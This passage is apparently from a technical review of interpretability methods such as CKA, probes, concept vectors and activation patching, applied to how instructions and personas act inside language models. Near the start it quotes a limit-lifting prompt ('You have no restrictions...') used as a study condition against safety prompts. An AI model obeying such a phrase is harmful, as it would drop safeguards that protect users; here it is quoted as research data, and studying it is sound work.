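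The other explanation is that CKA doesn't detect the same vector being added to every token's activations. Usama and Chang cite earlier evidence that a single direction in the activations controls refusal. If safety prompts push all tokens along that direction by a similar amount, the model could become much more likely to refuse while CKA stayed near 1.

They claim that restrictive prompts and a permissive one ("You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely.") engage "near-identical computational pathways". For each model, they plotted two curves of CKA by layer, one comparing the restrictive prompts with the no-prompt run and the other comparing the permissive prompt with the same run. The two curves had an average correlation of 0.997.

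Such a curve shows how much each layer changed, but not how. Suppose command C turns the values 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 1 and 2. Its CKA with the no-command run is 0.25, the same as for command B. But CKA between B and C is also 0.25, so they differ from each other as much as either differs from the original. Usama and Chang don't report a direct comparison between the restrictive and permissive runs. It would also help to know how well the safety curve correlates with the one for "Respond to the user." If that correlation is also about 0.99, the similarity probably comes from the model's layers in general and has little to do with safety.

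Usama and Chang used activation patching to check that the changed layers matter. With a system prompt in place, they replaced the activations at the five most-changed layers with those from the no-prompt run, then did the same for the five least-changed layers. They measured the resulting change in the share of output lines that looked like code on 10 coding queries. A model passed if the effect of patching the most-changed layers exceeded that of patching the least-changed layers by more than 0.01, and 16 of the 17 models passed.

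The margin is tiny, although the three largest models passed easily, with effects above 0.42 compared with effects below 0.03. A bigger weakness is the choice of layers to compare. Replacing activations with nearly identical ones can have little effect, so the least-changed layers were likely to show smaller effects. A harder test would compare layers that the prompt changed by similar amounts. Measuring code in answers to coding questions also can't show which layers matter for refusing a harmful request.

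Usama and Chang also found that models with more changed layers gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts (a rank correlation of 0.76). Qwen-2.5-1.5B had the fewest changed layers (3.6%) and OLMo-2-7B the most (68.8%). Some of the differences between models may come from the measure itself, because CKA gives the most weight to the dimensions that vary most. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with maximums of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A few very large, stable dimensions could keep Qwen's CKA close to 1 however much the rest of the layer changed, but this is a guess.

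### What a probe can and can't establish

Researchers call a classifier trained on activations a *probe*. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ( w · h + b )

where h is the activation vector, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability.

Usama and Chang trained probes to identify which of the five categories a system prompt belonged to, using the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. Across the 14 smaller models, the probes were right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. So the prompt's category can be decoded even at layers where CKA barely changes, as we'd expect if the prompt adds a similar vector at every token.

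The probes may have scored well by learning to recognise the individual prompts rather than what safety prompts have in common. There were only 19 prompts, each paired with the same 100 queries, and Usama and Chang don't say that they kept any prompt entirely out of training. To avoid this problem with "PRECISE MODE:", the experimenter should train the probe on some wordings of the request for accuracy and test it on others.

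Even if a probe works on new wordings, that wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes for 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and then told the model to avoid each concept. When they averaged the activations over all the tokens, the forbidden concept was almost as easy to detect as one that the prompt openly discussed. At the last token, it was easiest to detect in the first few layers and became harder to detect in later ones. The average includes the tokens of the forbidden word itself, so part of the probe's score comes from the word being in the prompt. The word's presence can't explain all of it, because prompts that described the concept without naming it also raised the score.

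### Measuring a concept named in advance

CKA can show that something changed, and a probe will find whatever separates its training examples. An experimenter can instead choose one concept before the test and predict which instruction will strengthen it. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the study of inserted concepts mentioned earlier.

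Lindsey gave nine Claude models a sentence to copy, such as one about a crooked painting, and told them to think about an unrelated word while writing it. In the comparison prompt, the instruction was *not* to think about the word. Each model wrote the same sentence with both instructions, so the wording of its answer can't explain differences in its activations.

The measure was a vector for each of 50 words. To make the one for "aquariums", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about aquariums", and subtracted the average for 100 other words. At each token t of the copied sentence, the strength of the concept is the cosine similarity between the activations h(t) and the word's vector v:

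strength(t) = h(t) · v / ( ‖h(t)‖ · ‖v‖ )

Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline. In all nine models, Lindsey found that the concept was above the baseline when the instruction was to think about it, and weaker when the instruction was not to, though still above the baseline in most models. The gap appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. By the last layer, the concept had faded to the baseline in Claude Opus 4.1 but not in the Claude 3 models.

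The negation alone might cause the gap between "think about" and "don't think about". To test this, Lindsey put sentences like "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" before the same copying task. The gap became much smaller or disappeared. With "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" and the matching threat of punishment, the gap was about as large as with the direct instruction. The effect seems to depend on giving the model itself a reason to think about the word.

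Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a version with images. They told a model to imagine something other than the object shown, or not to think about it, and the model then wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object shown. At layers in the last two-fifths of the network, the concept named in the instruction was stronger under "imagine" for 95 to 99% of 150 concepts. For an unrelated concept the figure was 35 to 59%, so the instruction didn't strengthen every concept.

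This is much better evidence about an instruction than a fall in CKA, because the result could easily have contradicted the prediction. But Lindsey warns that a vector may carry meanings other than the intended one. Because the output was identical under both instructions, the experiment also can't show that the stronger concept has any effect. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark the coming sentence as one for certain attention heads to attend to, but doesn't identify those heads.

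### Injected concepts

In the better-known experiments, Lindsey injected a concept and asked the model about it. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. With nothing injected, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

Adding a vector might just make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater and found no increase in "yes" answers. But in other models, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) both report that the injection raised "yes" answers just as much for unrelated questions, which accounts for all the apparent detection. The second study used small models and notes that larger ones may differ.

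Several studies reproduced the effect in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large models could often tell that something was wrong without being able to name the injected concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied any injection, but the probabilities behind its answers shifted somewhat when there was one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to MLP features spread over many directions, and finds that the ability comes from post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant).

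An injected vector for "dog" makes the model more likely to say "dog" anyway, which also confounds tests of whether it can name the concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues controlled for this by asking Gemma-3-27B for the first word that came to mind, with the same vector in place. It gave the exact word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. None of the five other models they tested showed a comparable advantage.

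These results come from vectors that researchers inserted, so they don't show what an ordinary instruction activates. They are also another reason not to rely on a model's account of itself, since even models that detect a disturbance often misidentify it.

### What a difference in activations licenses

For "PRECISE MODE:", the experimenter might choose in advance to look for doubt about the most obvious answer. They could build a vector for this concept from prompts that contain no command, by taking the activations for questions whose obvious answer is wrong and subtracting those for questions whose obvious answer is right. They would then measure the concept's strength at the last token of each question, which is the same under every prefix. As an invented example, suppose the average strength at one middle layer is 0.04 with no prefix, 0.05 with the meaningless string, 0.11 with the neutral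 instruction, 0.15 with "Answer accurately:" and 0.16 with "PRECISE MODE:".

If the differences also appear on new questions, the experimenter may conclude that in this model the command strengthens this direction more than a neutral instruction does, and that a paraphrase has nearly the same effect. The next experiment can then start from this layer and direction. The increase from 0.04 to 0.16 overstates the command's own effect, since more than half of it comes with any instruction.

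This comparison doesn't show that the stronger doubt makes the answers more accurate. The doubt could be a side effect, or even a result of the improvement, if the model has already settled on the less obvious answer by that layer. Even if the strength had stayed at 0.11 under "PRECISE MODE:", the command might still have worked along a direction that nobody measured, or at an earlier token. To find out whether the increase in doubt produces any of the 30 extra correct answers, the experimenter has to undo it while leaving the command in the prompt, and see whether the errors return.

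## Locating where an instruction acts by activation patching

In *activation patching*, an experimenter leaves a command in the prompt but overwrites the relevant activations with values from a run without the command. This can undo one internal effect of the command.

### The procedure

Patching starts from a *contrast pair*, two prompts that differ only in the instruction under test and lead to different answers. For the invented command, one prompt could be "PRECISE MODE: The capital of Australia is", which the model continues with "Canberra". The other could start with the neutral "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" and lead to "Sydney". The two prefixes should have the same number of tokens, so that each later word has the same position in both runs. When that's impossible, the experimenter can match positions approximately, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language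 Model* (2026) does by lining up the section headings of its prompts and interpolating between them.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs. The experimenter runs the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs the second prompt to see its normal output. The third run repeats the second prompt but replaces one activation with the stored value, and the later layers continue from there. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, present a browser tool that lets users do this without code by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid of layers and tokens onto the other's.

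Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence would show where the model represents the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" would show where it processes the landmark. This is why the second prompt above starts with a neutral instruction rather than the bare question.

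The usual measure is based on the difference between the two answers' logits:

LD = logit("Canberra") − logit("Sydney")

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The *clean* run is the one that shows the behaviour under study, here the run with "PRECISE MODE:", and the *corrupted* run is the other. Suppose LD is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch. The patch raises LD by 3, and the two runs differ by 5, so the recovery is 3/5, or 0.6.

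The patched model now prefers "Canberra", because LD is above zero. It would do so at any recovery above 0.4, so counting flipped answers can make a partial effect look complete. Recovery can also mislead, because a patch that wrecks the output and leaves the model with no preference between the two cities gives an LD of 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.4. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of conditional rules in prompts, guards against such cases by counting a flip only if the two permitted answers together have at least 30% of the probability.

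### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda use *denoising* to mean inserting clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* means inserting corrupted activations into the clean run, which tests whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Resetting the heads in H while "PRECISE MODE:" stays in the prompt is an example of noising.

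Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose component C produces the careful answer only if components A *and* B both carry the command's signal. Denoising A alone does not restore the careful answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone removes it. If C needs only A *or* B, denoising A restores the careful answer, while noising A has no effect because B is enough. An experimenter who tried only one of the two methods would miss A in one of these circuits.

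Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects what the head did. Restoring the whole residual-stream vector at the last position, after the last layer, gives a recovery of exactly 1 for any contrast pair. This is a useful check that the code works, but it gives no information about the mechanism.

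Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both directions as a practical step towards establishing necessity. To establish it, experimenters must also state what they hold fixed. Even if both tests succeed, other circuits might work equally well, as with the XOR networks.

### Choosing what to replace

The coarsest useful patch replaces the residual stream at one layer and one position. Replacing it at every position is pointless because the later layers then receive nothing from the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches and moving on to the outputs of single attention heads, MLPs or features. The last step is *path patching*, which passes a changed activation to only one chosen later component. It can show whether component A affects the output through component B, or directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal.

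Finer patches usually have smaller effects. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judges whether documents are relevant to a search query. Each prompt began with a sentence such as "You are a capable search assistant", or a negative version with words like "unreliable", and all versions had the same number of tokens. In the residual stream, the role's effect began at the role's own tokens, spread somewhat to the task instruction in the middle layers, and ended up at the last token. Patches at the query and the document had almost no effect. Mistral and Qwen models showed the same general pattern, though the shift in Qwen started only around layer 20.

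Patching single heads recovered much less. The highest scores were 0.124 at the last token and 0.056 at the role tokens. Yet removing even one of these heads could change performance a lot. Removal can have a larger effect because it deletes the head's entire output, while patching changes only what differs between the two roles. The heads may help compute relevance in general and also carry a little information about the role.

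### Pola and Balasubramanian's onset layer

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used patching to look for the layer where a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks:

| Task | Content | Instruction and answer | Changed instruction and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
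| Key–value | glyph: sigma, fruit: orange | glyph → sigma | fruit → orange |
| Quote attribution | Jack suggests the park, Ben the river | park → Jack | river → Ben |
| Letter selection | "moonlight" | first → m | last → t |

The two prompts in each pair differ only in the keyword. At each layer, Pola and Balasubramanian replaced the residual stream at the keyword with its value from the other prompt. The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the model then gave the other prompt's answer. It was high in the early layers and fell to nearly zero in later ones. They fitted a step function with one break to each flip-rate curve and called the layer at the break the *onset*. The onset varied across tasks and models, but the flip rate dropped in all of them. Two-step versions of the tasks, such as finding a value and then giving its first letter, had onsets at about the same depth as the simple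 versions.

As a control, they patched tokens in the content, and the flip rate was zero at every layer. This sounds reassuring, but the result could hardly have been different. The content comes before the keyword, and a token in these models can read only from itself and earlier tokens. The content's activations are therefore identical in both runs, so the patch replaces them with themselves. A more informative control would patch the keyword position with activations from a third keyword that has no answer in the content. If the answer often flipped to "orange" anyway, the flips would come partly from disruption. (By contrast, Wang and colleagues put the role first, so the document's activations could have carried it, and finding almost no effect there does tell us something.)

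The step function also returns a layer for any curve, even one that declines gradually. The drop looks real, but interpreting it is harder.

Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the onset is where execution begins. The drop in flip rate shows that replacing the keyword's activations no longer matters, presumably because other positions already have the information they need. A model could copy "fruit" to a later token at layer 12 and look up the value only at layer 20, and the flip rate would still fall at layer 12. The two-step tasks also fit this explanation, since they too require the model to move just one keyword.

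Patches at the last token changed almost no answers before the onset and more after it, which again fits information moving between positions. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports a similar pattern in distilled DeepSeek R1 models, where patches at a decisive reasoning token lose their effect at about the layers where patches at the answer tokens start to work. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama adds a number of days to a weekday. Patches at the weekday's token stop working after layers 15 to 17, where the model seems to copy the day to the last token, and the result appears at the last token around layer 18.

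To test whether a patched vector carries an instruction or the result of executing it, the experimenter can change the content of the prompt as well as the keyword. Suppose the original prompt asks for the glyph and lists "fruit: orange", while a second prompt asks for the fruit and lists "fruit: mango". If a vector patched in from the second prompt carries only the request for a fruit, the model should answer "orange", the fruit in the original prompt. If the vector already carries the result, the model should answer "mango".

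*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) separates the stages in a similar way in a model that handles images and text. The prompt names a shape, and the model answers with a letter. Up to layer 19, the token for the shape carries the request. Around layer 20, patching that token transfers a pointer to the requested item in 36.1% of test cases. Patching a later token, a colon, transfers the pointer in layers 23 to 29, with a peak of 78.6%, and transfers the answer letter itself only from layer 30.

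In that model, some of the execution happens at the instruction's token before the information leaves it, and the rest happens up to ten layers later. The onset layer is therefore good evidence of when the keyword's position stops mattering, but execution may start before or after that layer.

### Persona instructions

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave Llama 3.2 1B about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with system prompts such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student". For each of ten pairs of personas, they selected the questions the model answered correctly with the first persona and incorrectly with the second. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose compared with the average logit of all four options.

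The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first MLP, patching only the persona word had nearly as much effect as patching every position, but this effect faded quickly in later MLPs. Only MLPs near the end affected the output directly. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs build a representation of the persona, which the middle attention layers then use. Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results, as did Qwen 2.5 1.5B with some anomalies.

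This plausibly explains how one changed word reaches the answer, but the link to personas is weaker. Each pair had only 71 to 300 selected questions, and nearly as many changed in the opposite direction. "Good" beat "bad" on 272 questions and lost on 245. "Yellow" beat "Asian" slightly more often than it lost, 198 times to 185. Many of these questions were probably near-ties where any small edit could change the answer. Testing pairs such as "tall student" and "young student" would show whether neutral words take the same route.

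The early MLPs may not be specific to personas either. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first layers of GPT-2 XL because the model's first MLP matters for every task.

The choice of questions also affects a claim about bias. Poonia and Jain chose 262 questions that the model answered correctly with the "helpful assistant" prompt and incorrectly with the "Asian student" prompt. Copying activations from the first run into the second was therefore bound to make the correct answers more likely if the patch worked. They observed this increase and infer that the persona introduces a bias that harms reasoning, but the same patch would tend to make the answers worse on another 227 questions.

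### "Do not use the word"

Negative instructions produce a larger behavioural effect. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an expected one-word answer, such as "Paris", and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or above. With sampling switched off, the model broke the instruction on 624 prompts.

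Rana patched 250 prompts, half of them failures. At the position just before the answer, Rana replaced one layer's residual stream in the run with the instruction by its value from the run without it. The table shows how much this changed the forbidden word's probability, with the layers numbered from 0 to 27:

| Outcome | Layers 0–17 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
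| Successes | under 0.01 in size | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Failures | under 0.01 in size | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The early layers have no effect because, as Rana notes, later layers can still read the instruction from its own tokens. Rana takes the other columns as causal evidence that the late layers carry the instruction's effect, which runs in opposite directions for successes and failures.

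The opposite signs are less informative than they look. A patch after the last layer restores the output from the run without the instruction, so the +0.38 at layer 27 is the instruction's total effect on the patched successes. The negative values at layer 27 likewise mean that the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability, on average, in the patched failures. But those failures were unrepresentative, since the instruction raised the probability in only 27% of all failures. Rana sampled equal numbers of prompts from five levels of initial probability, while about 70% of all failures were at the highest level. At that level, the instruction usually lowered the word's probability, but not enough.

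In failures, nearly the whole effect is present by layer 24, whereas in successes, a patch at layer 24 or 25 does little and only the last two layers show a large effect. One explanation is that after an earlier patch, the remaining layers attend to the instruction again and suppress the word anyway. Replacing one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention seems to account for the suppression.

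In Rana's first version, each patch reused a stored state that earlier patches had already modified, a bug that is easy to miss. The corrected code checks that patching nothing leaves the output exactly the same.

### Matched controls in the dictator game

A patch may change the model's answer simply because it changes enough of the activations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* by patching several groups of features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous recipient. The model gave 49.1% on average when told that it was "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous".

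Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two prompts, including in eight reworded versions. They then sorted some of these by how active they were on other tasks. "System 2" features were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems, and "System 1" features on tasks such as judging sentiment. (The names describe the tasks and don't imply that the model thinks as people do.)

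With the generous prompt in place, they set each group in turn to its values from the selfish run:

| Features patched | Fall in giving, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 328 "System 2" features | 10.3 |
| 327 "System 1" features | 1.0 |
| Random unclassified features, matched in number | 0.6 |

The "System 2" features account for 10.3 points of the 27-point difference between the prompts, and the reverse patch raised giving under the selfish prompt. Because the other groups also came from features that differ between the prompts, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison with no patch.

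The unclassified group is an imperfect control because it includes features that were rarely active on the other tasks, so patching them may have changed less. The "System 1" features are a better control because they had to meet the same activity requirement, but they are more common in layers 13 to 20, while "System 2" features are more common in layers 21 to 26. A tighter control would also match the layers and the total change in activation.

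Zhang and colleagues also combined the two classified groups into a vector and added it to the model's activations. The vector changed behaviour in several other economic games but had a negligible effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't push all numerical answers up or down.

### Results that depend on the method

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda showed that reasonable choices of method can lead to different circuits. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary" using a well-studied set of heads. Two of these heads work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for another and measured the change in logit difference, they detected both. When they used the probability of the right answer to measure the same patches, they detected only one. Measuring probability can miss such heads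 because the probability of an already very unlikely answer can't fall much further.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the results. An older method adds random noise to the key words instead of replacing them. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the MLP effects two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words and measuring effects by logit difference.

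If a result changes with the metric, that change needs an explanation before anyone names a component after a command. Metrics do sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) used two quite different metrics on Llama-3.1-8B and found nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons, at least on the task it shows.

### Activations the model would never produce

Replacing only part of an activation vector can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case in which a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. They also found that several common intervention methods produce activations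 that diverge from natural ones. This divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and the model may still produce the expected answer.

Comparing patches that disturb the activations equally can help test whether an effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3. At both positions, the activations before patching had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the clean ones, but one patch recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the other −1.4%. General disruption can't easily explain that difference.

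However, the size of the disturbance doesn't show whether a patch used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four models pathways that stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to find out which successful patches had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", those patches were typically closer to the nearest natural activations than the successful patches that didn't depend on the pathways.

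Liu and Chen had more success looking downstream of the patch. They limited each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and checked how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified models, none of the successful patches that replaced a whole vector depended on activity outside those ranges. This supports the use of ordinary patching, although the tasks involved only simple grammar. The check also misses almost every planted pathway that keeps each neuron within its usual range but combines the neurons' values in unusual ways.

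### Later components that compensate

When an experimenter disables a component, others may make up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which this compensation came to about 70% of the original effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads and MLPs whose contributions to the answer had increased accounted for 0.51 of those logits.

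Backup heads, which can take over when the main heads are removed, are hard to identify in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared two ways of finding eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking all the heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from other heads (a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

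Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on in response to damage. Instead, they oppose the main component all the time, and removing it also removes the reason for their opposition. In four models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the signal in one or two key neurons. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. If a later component has a constant tendency to oppose the signal, its contribution E to the answer should follow a straight line:

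E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal. A negative γ means the component opposes the signal, so its contribution rises as λ falls. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. These components were chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

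If later heads counteract H in this way, resetting H will add fewer errors than expected from H's own contribution. A result slightly below the predicted 295 errors would therefore be only weak evidence against H. The experimenter could reset H gradually, or reset it together with the heads suspected of compensating.

### Misleading subspace patches

The "doubt" measured earlier is a direction in the activations, so resetting it replaces only one component of a vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warned that such a patch can work for the wrong reason, by combining two unrelated directions.

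Suppose that direction u is −1 without the command and +1 with it, but no later component reads it. Direction w strongly affects the answer, but is 0 in both runs. An experimenter who patches along the diagonal between them, (u + w)/√2, sees a difference between the runs because of u. Copying the diagonal component from the command run changes the activations as follows:

(u, w) = (−1, 0) → (0, 1)

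The patch has switched on w, and the answer changes even though the command never uses w. Replacing the whole vector would give (+1, 0) and leave the answer alone. A warning sign is therefore a patch along one direction that does *more* than replacing everything at the same place. (This can also happen for innocent reasons, for instance if the rest of the vector opposes the direction.)

The risk is greatest when a search picks the direction that changes the answer most. Liu and Chen ran such a search in models with planted pathways that drove neurons outside their usual ranges, and 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. Directions built from average differences, like the one for doubt, looked much safer in unmodified models, where at most 0.2% of successes depended on activity outside the usual ranges.

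To test "PRECISE MODE:", the experimenter would run the model with that command and reset the doubt direction, at the last token of each question, to its value under the neutral instruction "ANSWER THE QUESTION:". They would repeat the reset with control directions that change the activations by equal amounts, and separately with the whole activation vector. Suppose errors rise from 280 to 298 after the doubt reset, to 283 after the control resets, and to 304 after the whole-vector reset. The doubt direction would then account for a good part of the command's advantage over the neutral instruction, at that layer and position and on those questions.

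## Extracting an instruction's representation and moving it to another prompt

The patches in the dictator game and the other experiments above swapped activations between two runs with the same content. A stronger test is whether an instruction's representation can be moved to new questions. The experimenter records activations from many prompts that contain the instruction, averages them into a vector so that the differences between questions mostly cancel out, and inserts that vector while the model processes a prompt with no instruction. If the model then does the task on a new question, the vector contains enough information to specify the task.

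Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first tried a simple version of this. They gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lists of words with their opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token. When they added this average to layer 12 while GPT-J processed a new word alone, the model produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time.

### Function vectors

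Todd and colleagues got much better results from a few selected attention heads. A *function vector* is a vector built from the outputs of selected heads that makes a model perform a task when added to its activations. Their procedure used lists of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted it to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* Their version has six steps:

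1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "Map a country to its capital city" followed by a question about Egypt. For each head, average the output at the last token over 100 of these prompts. Call the average ā.
2. Make uninformative prompts by replacing the instruction with text that gives no information about the task.
3. Run the model on an uninformative prompt with one head's output set to ā, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer:

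   effect(head) = P(correct, with the head's output set to ā) − P(correct)

4. Average each head's effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the 20 heads with the largest averages.
5. Add up the ā vectors of those 20 heads for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contains only a question, about one third of the way through the layers.

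In the original version, the uninformative prompts were lists of examples with the answers shuffled, and the number of heads ranged from 10 in GPT-J to 100 in Llama 2 70B. Averaged over six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, GPT-J correctly answered 5.5% of questions asked without examples, and 57.5% when the vector was added. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means" with the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

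Function vectors seem to do more than make a group of likely answers more probable. Decoding the capitals vector directly does give tokens such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok". But when Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match the antonym vector's top 100 tokens, it gave 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers must process them further.

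Step 4 averages over tasks, so the same heads carry the vector for antonyms, capitals and every other task in the set. Only the vector's content is specific to a task. If "PRECISE MODE:" is shown to act through function-vector heads, it acts through heads that many tasks share, so those heads alone can't be the command's own circuit.

### The same task through different heads

Davidson and colleagues used 50 of the datasets from the original study. A large Llama model wrote candidate instructions for each task, and they kept the five that worked best. They made uninformative baseline prompts in three ways: from strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, from passages of real text, and from instructions for other tasks. A prompt with another task's instruction still gives the model a task, so this baseline should single out heads that carry information about the specific task.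 The other two can also pick up heads that respond to having any task. In practice, all three baselines led to similar heads, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the results.

In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from under 20% to over 50%. The method failed most clearly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where one third of the way through the layers seems to be the wrong depth. It worked better in post-trained models. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, the vectors improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences between answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

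Davidson and colleagues then compared the top 20 heads for instructions with the top 20 for lists of examples of the same tasks. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

This overlap is still far more than chance would produce. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share 0.4 on average. Cutting the lists off at 20 can also exaggerate the difference between them, since a head ranked 19th on one and 22nd on the other doesn't count as shared. This is more likely with instructions because their effects are smaller and spread over more heads.

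Swapping activations gives better evidence that the difference between the two lists of heads matters. When Davidson and colleagues combined the heads chosen for one kind of prompt with activations from the other kind, accuracy fell. Heads chosen with instructions still worked fairly well with activations from example prompts, and their accuracy usually fell less than that of heads chosen with examples. Heads unrelated to either list gave baseline accuracy or worse.

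Adding both vectors to the same prompt usually worked better than adding one, perhaps partly because they carry different information. Part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention, since adding one vector twice did about as well in some models.

A task therefore doesn't have a single circuit, because an instruction and a list of examples introduce it through mostly different heads. A phrase such as "the antonym circuit" is incomplete unless it specifies how the prompt asks for antonyms. The later components that turn "hot" into "cold" may be the same in both cases, but this method doesn't examine them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't prove that no common representation exists. The tasks were simple and the models fairly small.

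### Instruction vectors

A function vector comes from the end of the prompt, after the model has read the question. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied an *instruction vector*, which comes from before the question begins. It is the residual stream's representation at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in a base version and two post-trained ones. Four of their eight tasks formed pairs that shared the same questions, such as giving an adjective's comparative or its antonym.

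They first checked whether the vectors identify the task. With 200 rewordings of each instruction, a linear probe identified the right task more than 98% of the time in both base and post-trained models. This reasonably tests whether the representation survives rewording, but eight tasks as different as naming a colour and spotting sarcasm should be easy to tell apart by their vocabulary alone.

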